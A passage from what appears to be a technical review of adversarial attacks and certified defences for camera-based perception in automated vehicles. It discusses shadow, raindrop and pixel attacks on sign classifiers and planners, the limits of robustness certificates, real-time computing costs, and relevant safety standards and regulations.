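A generator may reproduce almost all of an image change and still miss an important part. Suppose a haze changes an image by an ℓ2 distance of 15, and the generator can produce a component of size 14.9. If the rest is at right angles to this component, its size is

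√(15² − 14.9²) = √2.99 ≈ 1.7.

The generator captures 98.7% of the squared change, but the part it misses has a size of 1.7, which is at least about three times the average size of SmoothFool's lightly smoothed perturbations on ImageNet, so a latent certificate for the generated haze doesn't cover the real haze.

The gaps in practice may be larger. Wong and Kolter report an average approximation error of 0.006 for their lighting generator. If this is a mean squared error with pixel values from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 20 of 255 levels per colour value, and the ℓ2 distance over one of their 125-by-187-pixel images is about 20 on the 0-to-1 scale.

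A latent certificate covers generated changes to the original image. Adding an ordinary pixel certificate extends coverage to small pixel changes to the original image, but not to small pixel changes to a generated image. Suppose "stop" leads the runner-up by 10 points, the worst generated haze reduces the lead by 8, and the worst pixel change within the certified radius reduces it by 7. Each certificate is valid on its own, but if the losses add up, the two changes together leave "stop" 5 points behind. Smoothing adds another obstacle, because voting over latent noise and voting over pixel noise create different classifiers, and a certificate for one doesn't apply to the other.

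A valid proof has to treat both changes together. One way is to add noise to the control values and the pixels in the same vote. The two changes then share a budget, as contrast and brightness do in TSS:

√((‖u‖/σ_z)² + (‖r‖/σ_x)²) < Φ⁻¹(pA),

where u is the change to the control values, r the remaining pixel change, and σ_z and σ_x the two noise levels. With pA = 0.99 the budget is 2.33. If σ_x = 1, a remainder of 1.7 leaves about 1.6 for the control values, so the latent radius shrinks by about a third. The classifier also has to work under both kinds of noise, which will probably lower pA.

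Another way is to use a network with a known Lipschitz constant L. If a verifier proves that the margin stays above m for every generated picture, the label also holds under any further pixel change r with √2 · L · ‖r‖₂ < m. For a remainder of 1.7 and L = 1, the margin has to stay above about 2.4. Proving only that the label is the same for every generated picture would not be enough, because the margin could still be close to zero.

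### An attacker with a different generator

A latent certificate covers any picture in the certified set, even if an attacker made it with a different generator or by some other method. A joint certificate also covers pictures that are close enough to that set. Neither certificate guarantees anything about other pictures, however natural they look.

The defender usually can't establish in advance that an unknown generator stays within these limits. In a moving car, even measuring the distance between a received picture and the set would require the clean image. Some certified sets also cover only a small part of what their own generators can produce. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) certifies face recognition against changes along five directions, such as pose and smile, in a 512-dimensional latent space.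 An attacker with the same generator can leave that set by moving in any other direction.

An attack can easily produce images outside a learned set, as Perlin-noise fog shows. Even a certificate for every density of plain fog would not cover the small adjustments that Zhuang and colleagues' attack makes to the fog. These adjustments can reach an ℓ2 norm of 14.6 in a 224-by-224 colour image.

Yuan and colleagues state that GCERT can't certify changes that are missing from its generator's training data. They suggest adding examples of a new change to that data and say a few dozen are enough. This helps once the defender has seen the attack, but the retrained generator defines a new set, which needs new certificates.

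Classifiers can be robust to changes the generator hasn't learned, but this isn't guaranteed, and Wong and Kolter warn against expecting it. They tested their CIFAR-10 classifiers on three such kinds of corruption. With the least smoothing noise, accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 68.1% for an ordinary network. With the most noise, which gave the best certified accuracy at the median radius, it was 65.0%, slightly below the ordinary network's.

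## What do the attacks and guarantees amount to on a moving vehicle?

Most of the smooth and generated disturbances so far have been applied only to image files. To affect a vehicle on the road, a disturbance must still work when a camera captures it, last for many frames, and cause errors that the software between the classifier and the brakes doesn't correct.

### Shadows on traffic signs

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, tested whether an ordinary-looking shadow can make a classifier misread a sign. Their cast-shadow attack is unrelated to the Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues, despite the shared name.

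To make their shadows realistic, Zhong and colleagues measured photographs of real ones and found that a shaded surface kept 43% of its lightness on average and barely changed colour. In the digital tests, they darkened a triangle on each sign and searched for the position that most reduced the score of the correct label, using only the classifier's scores. With a shadow of average darkness, the search succeeded after about 91 queries for US signs and 127 for German ones.

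| Lightness left in the shadow | Success on US signs (LISA) | Success on German signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 97.37% |
| 43% (average shadow) | 98.23% | 90.47% |
| 70% | 72.71% | 66.73% |

The test left out signs that were already dark and covered only the 16 most common of 47 US classes.

Norm-based certificates don't come close to covering such a shadow. At 43% lightness, a white pixel drops from 255 to about 100. If the shadow covers a quarter of a white 64-by-64 picture, the change has an ℓ2 norm of 33, more than 17 times the maximum radius of 1.9 in the earlier smoothing example. The shadow is also far larger than the patch in CrossCert's tests, which covers 2% of the picture.

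A simulated shadow is smooth inside, but at its edge the brightness drops by more than half from one pixel to the next. Real shadows have softer edges because the sun is a disc about half a degree wide. If the object casting the shadow is one metre from the sign, the edge is about 9 millimetres wide, which is about one pixel in a picture 64 pixels wide of a 60-centimetre sign. If the object is ten metres away, the edge is about 9 centimetres wide, or about ten pixels. The results therefore provide little evidence about soft shadows, such as that of a distant tree.

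Outdoors, Zhong and colleagues filmed one shaded US "speed limit 25" sign with a camera moving towards it. The classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames and returned "speed limit 35" in 95.91% of them. In indoor tests with artificial light and four signs, it misread between 95% and 100% of the frames, and the most common wrong label accounted for 71% to 93%.

A wrong label this steady would survive a vote over several frames. But Zhong and colleagues drew the box around the sign by hand in every outdoor frame, whereas a car's detector has to find the sign itself. The attack also needs one strong light source. In a simulation of the moving sun, each shadow worked for dozens of seconds to several minutes.

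### A defence against shadows

Training on images with random shadows helps a little. Zhong and colleagues report that it cut the attack's success from 98% to 59% on US signs and from 90% to 74% on German ones.

Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, combined this training with a fourth image channel, alongside red, green and blue, that marks edges, since people recognize signs by their outlines and symbols. On German signs with an average shadow, this classifier resisted 78% of attacks, while one trained only on random shadows resisted 28%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 98%. The attack could query the defended classifier, so the comparison is fair, though a longer search might succeed more often. Wang and colleagues call the result insufficient for critical tasks such as sign recognition.

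They also describe the defence as certifiable, but their theorem only bounds how much a shadow of a given darkness can change the image. A certificate would have to show that the label stays the same under a change of that size. The theorem also treats the conversion from lightness and colour to red, green and blue as a matrix multiplication, although the standard conversion isn't linear.

Seven numbers describe a triangular shadow (two coordinates for each corner, plus the darkness), so a certificate over these physical parameters is possible in principle. However, even a coarse grid of 32 by 32 points allows about 178 million triangles, and a proof would also have to cover the positions between grid points.

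### Water on the lens

In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested real water drops. They sprayed water at random onto a sheet of glass, moved the glass in front of a camera filming pictures on a screen, and recorded five seconds of video for each picture. The drops caused an error for 54% of the Chinese traffic signs, 59% of the German ones and 92% of the everyday photographs.

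These rates are much less alarming than they look, because one misread frame in five seconds counted as a success. If the camera recorded 30 frames a second and errors were independent, a classifier that misread only one frame in 200 would fail this test on 53% of pictures.

Liu and colleagues also trained a GAN to generate realistic drops, then retrained the classifiers on its images. Retraining cut the attack's success rate with real drops from 54% to 27% on Chinese signs and from 59% to 37% on German ones, and slightly raised accuracy on clean signs. The generated images thus helped against real drops, but the result doesn't guarantee robustness.

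An attacker can also choose where the drops go. In *AdvRain*, Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023) propose a transparent lens sticker with a pattern of blurred drops. Their results all come from simulated drops on ImageNet and Caltech-101 photographs, none of them road scenes. In one example, the classifier's accuracy was 97% with randomly placed drops and 40% with drops in the most damaging positions a search found.

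In the results table, accuracy fell to 59% on ImageNet and 69% on Caltech-101 with 20 chosen drops, but the abstract gives larger losses, of more than 45 and 40 percentage points. The effect varied greatly between classes. With 20 drops, the classifier still recognized 82% of parrots but only 22% of Walker hounds, which resemble many other breeds in ImageNet. Speed-limit signs differ from each other only in their digits, so drops may affect them more like the hounds than the parrots, but this would need a test on signs.

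### When a misread frame matters

Driving software can ignore errors that last only a frame or two, so an occasional misreading caused by a raindrop may never affect the car.

Many commercial systems also keep a sign in memory after detecting it, even if later frames no longer show it. This appears to be a major reason why laboratory success rates don't carry over to products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall success rates were much lower than the original papers had suggested.

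A car's memory of earlier frames makes it hard to hide a sign. If a sticker hides a stop sign in 95% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance that the car misses the sign in all 60 frames of a two-second approach is only about 5%. Errors in neighbouring frames are usually related, so the true figure would be higher, but still below 95%. Memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because a brief success can last. With the shaded speed limit, the car would remember the wrong number.

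Other sensors help with some camera errors more than others. Radar can measure the distance to the car ahead, which exposes a false estimate from the camera, but it can't read the number on a sign. A map might contradict the camera if it misreads that number.

In the last step, control, a steering error has to last long enough to move the car sideways, so a single bad frame may do nothing. By the lane-keeping formula that Ghalan and colleagues use, an error of 3.5 degrees at the front wheels, held for 1.85 seconds at 20 mph, moves a car about 2.8 metres sideways.

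In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) searched for disturbances that last this way. For each driving video, they computed one faint pattern and added it to every frame. On 14 urban videos, the average steering error was 29.2 and 25.6 degrees for two networks, but only 3.54 degrees for the third. The attack also changed the networks' speed commands. The tests were offline, so the next frame showed the same road whatever the network had done. In a moving car, a wrong turn would change the view, and that change might correct the error or make it worse.

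### OpenPilot and four kinds of defence

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the vision network of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used on public roads. The network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. They altered the pixels around that vehicle in recorded videos and measured how much the estimate differed from the one for the unaltered frame. They also tested YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on stop signs.

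The defences were image filters, adversarial training, contrastive learning (which trains a network to produce similar internal features for different versions of one image) and a diffusion model that repairs the image. Contrastive learning was tried only on stop signs. The table shows the average distance error under the strongest attack, Auto-PGD. A positive number means the vehicle ahead seems further away than in the clean frame.

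| Defence | Vehicle within 20 m | Vehicle at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m |
| Median filter | 25.57 m | 2.20 m |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 m | −21.25 m |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 m | 1.47 m |
| Diffusion model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m |

Without a defence, an attack would make a car 15 metres ahead seem almost 50 metres away. At 50 km/h, a one-second gap would look like three and a half seconds. Random noise of the kind cameras produce moved the estimate by only 0.30 metres, so the danger at close range comes from optimizing the perturbation.

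Several defences replaced one error with another. Random resizing made distant vehicles seem more than 20 metres closer than they were, which could cause needless braking. The network with mixed adversarial training did well in this table, but with plain random noise it underestimated the distance to vehicles 60 to 80 metres away by about 43 metres.

The stop-sign results are harder to interpret. Random noise lowered the detector's average precision to 70.5%, while Auto-PGD, normally a much stronger attack, lowered it only to 95.1%. Auto-PGD was probably poorly suited to this detector, so high scores against it are weak evidence that a defence works. Training on one attack could also make a detector more vulnerable to another. A detector trained on sticker attacks scored 40.8% against a simple one-step pixel attack, compared with 72.7% for the original detector.

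None of these tests used smooth perturbations, which tend to pass through such filters. Chen and colleagues also tested only the vision networks, without the tracking and control software that would normally use their output.

### Planners that pick a path

An end-to-end planner is a single system that turns camera images into a planned path. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such planners in *Off the Rails*. Each planner uses the camera images to score a fixed list of possible paths, then returns the highest-scoring one. If a safe path scores only slightly higher than a dangerous one, a small change to the image can reverse their order.

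This resembles the margin of a classifier, but a label certificate would be stricter than necessary, because many paths in the list are safe and switching between two safe paths does no harm. A useful certificate would show that no dangerous path can be chosen.

The attack changes every pixel of the front camera image by up to 8 levels. It is designed to produce unsafe paths by rewarding fast forward motion, sideways drift and abrupt braking. The next table shows the share of scenes on the NAVSIM driving benchmark in which the chosen path led to a collision that was the automated car's fault. The collision rates without the attack differ because the two tests used different sets of scenes.

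| Planner | Clean | Pixel attack | Clean, patch test | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The paper's conclusion gives the top collision rate as 60.4%, but that figure matches the rate at which GTRS-DP left the road.

For the patch attack, Bouzidi and colleagues digitally pasted one printed-style pattern onto other vehicles in the scene. The attack was weaker partly because the same pattern had to work in every scene. A patch with a random texture had almost no effect on collisions.

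Another comparison shows that disturbed perception is a poor predictor of bad driving. An attack that pushed the network's internal features as far as possible from their clean values left DiffusionDrive's collision rate at 1.0% and lowered GTRS-Dense's from 7.9% to 5.7%. Attacks that optimized the path itself caused the most collisions.

These rates don't predict crashes on the road. NAVSIM scores a planned path without simulating how other road users would react or letting the car correct its plan in later frames. The pixel attack also requires access to the planner's weights and the camera's data, and it takes one to two seconds to compute, which is too slow to make a new disturbance for each live frame. None of the four planners checks its path for collisions after choosing it. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding such a check, which would help most if it used a sensor the attacker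 can't reach.

The attack doesn't produce smooth perturbations, and a norm of 8 levels is within the range that researchers study when they apply bound propagation to small classifiers. Even with a limit of 2 levels, the attack raised GTRS-Aug's collision rate from 11.4% to 30.4% on a smaller set of scenes.

### A guarantee that reaches the steering

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, connect a vision certificate to a proof about the car's motion. The camera's task is to judge how slippery the road is:

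1. A smoothed classifier labels the road conditions, for example as sunny, light rain, heavy rain or snow.
2. A table converts the label into a range for the tyres' cornering stiffness, the sideways force they produce for a given slip angle. For asphalt, the range is 80,000 to 120,000 newtons per radian in sunshine and 20,000 to 40,000 in snow.
3. The controller chooses a speed and steering response that keep the car stable for every value in that range.

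The safety certificate allows the label to change as long as the new one makes the car more cautious. Heavy rain may be read as snow, for example, but not as sunshine. The certified radius comes from the usual smoothing formula, with the most likely unsafe label as the runner-up. Suppose the noisy copies of a rainy image give 60% of the votes to heavy rain, 30% to snow, 8% to light rain and 2% to sunshine. With σ = 0.5, an ordinary certificate compares heavy rain with snow and has a radius of 0.19. For the same image and network, the safety certificate has a radius of 0.41, because it ignores the harmless confusion with snow and compares heavy rain with light rain.

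The table shows how unstable the steering is when an attack tries to make the road look less slippery than it is. Zero means stable, and the paper gives no unit.

| Images | No attack | Attack, ordinary classifier | Attack, smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator | 0 | 200 | 6.36 |
| RTK, real roads | 0 | 37.50 | 18.99 |
| RobotCar, real roads | 0 | 61.50 | 6.82 |

Smoothing clearly helped, but the last column shows the best of three noise levels for each dataset. With the most noise, the CARLA result was 25. Yang and colleagues give the attack's size only as 255. If this is an ℓ2 norm in brightness levels, it equals 1.0 on the usual scale, which exceeds the average certified radius of about 0.6 at the lowest noise level. Many of the attacks would then lie outside the certificate, so the remaining instability would be expected.

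A second version estimates the stiffness as a number and uses percentiles, as Chiang and colleagues do for boxes. Under attack, its instability fell from 200 to zero on all three datasets, with almost no loss of speed. The guarantee holds only if the engineer has chosen a limit at least as large as the attack, although Yang and colleagues state that it holds for perturbations of any size. A larger limit widens the range of possible stiffness values, so the car has to slow down, and it can always satisfy the conditions by standing still.

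The proof also has to start from the image the car receives, which may already have been attacked. Suppose the clean estimate is within 3 units of the true stiffness and the attack can move the estimate by 5. The attacked estimate may then be 8 units from the true value. The paper's formula uses the larger of the two errors, which is enough for a bound centered on the clean image, but a bound centered on the received image needs their sum.

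Two assumptions matter more on a real road. The first is that the true stiffness lies in the range for its label, which fails if a sunny road has a patch of ice. The second is that the classifier labels the clean image correctly. If it labels a clean picture of a snowy road "sunny", every other label counts as safe, so the certificate holds but gives no protection. The certificate also still covers only perturbations within a small ℓ2 ball.

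### What fits between two frames

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Suppose one run of a network takes 5 milliseconds on the car's computer. The table shows how long several methods would take if they did their runs one after another.

| Method | Runs per image | Time at 5 ms per run |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 1 | 5 ms |
| SegCertify with 100 noisy copies | At least 100 | 0.5 s |
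| ObjectSeeker | 121 | 0.6 s |
| Median smoothing for a detector | 2,000 | 10 s |
| Smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues | 100,100 | 8 minutes |

Parallel hardware shortens these times, but fitting 2,000 runs into 33 milliseconds would take about 300 times the computing power.

Using fewer noisy copies saves time, but too few cannot produce a certificate. The car has time to run the classifier six times per frame. Even if all six votes agree, they show with 99.9% confidence only that the label's true probability is above 0.001^(1/6), or 32%. A certificate requires more than 50%, which takes at least ten identical votes, not counting the runs that choose the candidate label. At this speed, a standard smoothing certificate for every frame is therefore impossible, however stable the classifier is.

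Some decisions can wait longer, because road conditions usually change over seconds and a sign stays in view for many frames. A full second allows 200 runs. If all 200 votes agree and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.91, about half the maximum for 100,000 copies. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that second, and the certificate covers only the frame that was copied.

Uncertified defences must also fit within the roughly 33 milliseconds available for each frame. The filters that Chen and colleagues tested take about 20 milliseconds, and their diffusion model takes one to two seconds. Adversarial training adds no processing time once the network is in the car.

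### What standards and laws require

The main standards and laws for automated vehicles require manufacturers to identify risks, reduce them and give evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, but none requires a mathematical robustness certificate.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, such as when a camera can't cope with glare. Manufacturers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures and test the system against them. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a shadow on a stop sign is within its scope if a tree cast it, but may not be if an attacker did. A robustness certificate doesn't depend on what cast the shadow.

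ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It gives guidance on training data, testing, monitoring and the safety argument for a system with learned components. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe enough. It largely lets the developer choose the technology and evidence. A certificate could form part of either argument, but the developer would still have to show that the certificate's perturbation set matches conditions on the road.

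UN Regulation 155 covers deliberate manipulation. In countries that apply it, manufacturers must assess cyber risks and protect their vehicles against them to get type approval. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, though its example is a magnet near a gearbox sensor, not a picture in front of a camera. Manufacturers also need a "certificate of compliance", but it covers their system for managing cyber risks and is not a proof about a neural network.

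The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to addressing the subject. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately robust and, where relevant, to have measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, but it doesn't require a proof of robustness. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to vehicles under EU type approval, but the European Commission has to take its requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.
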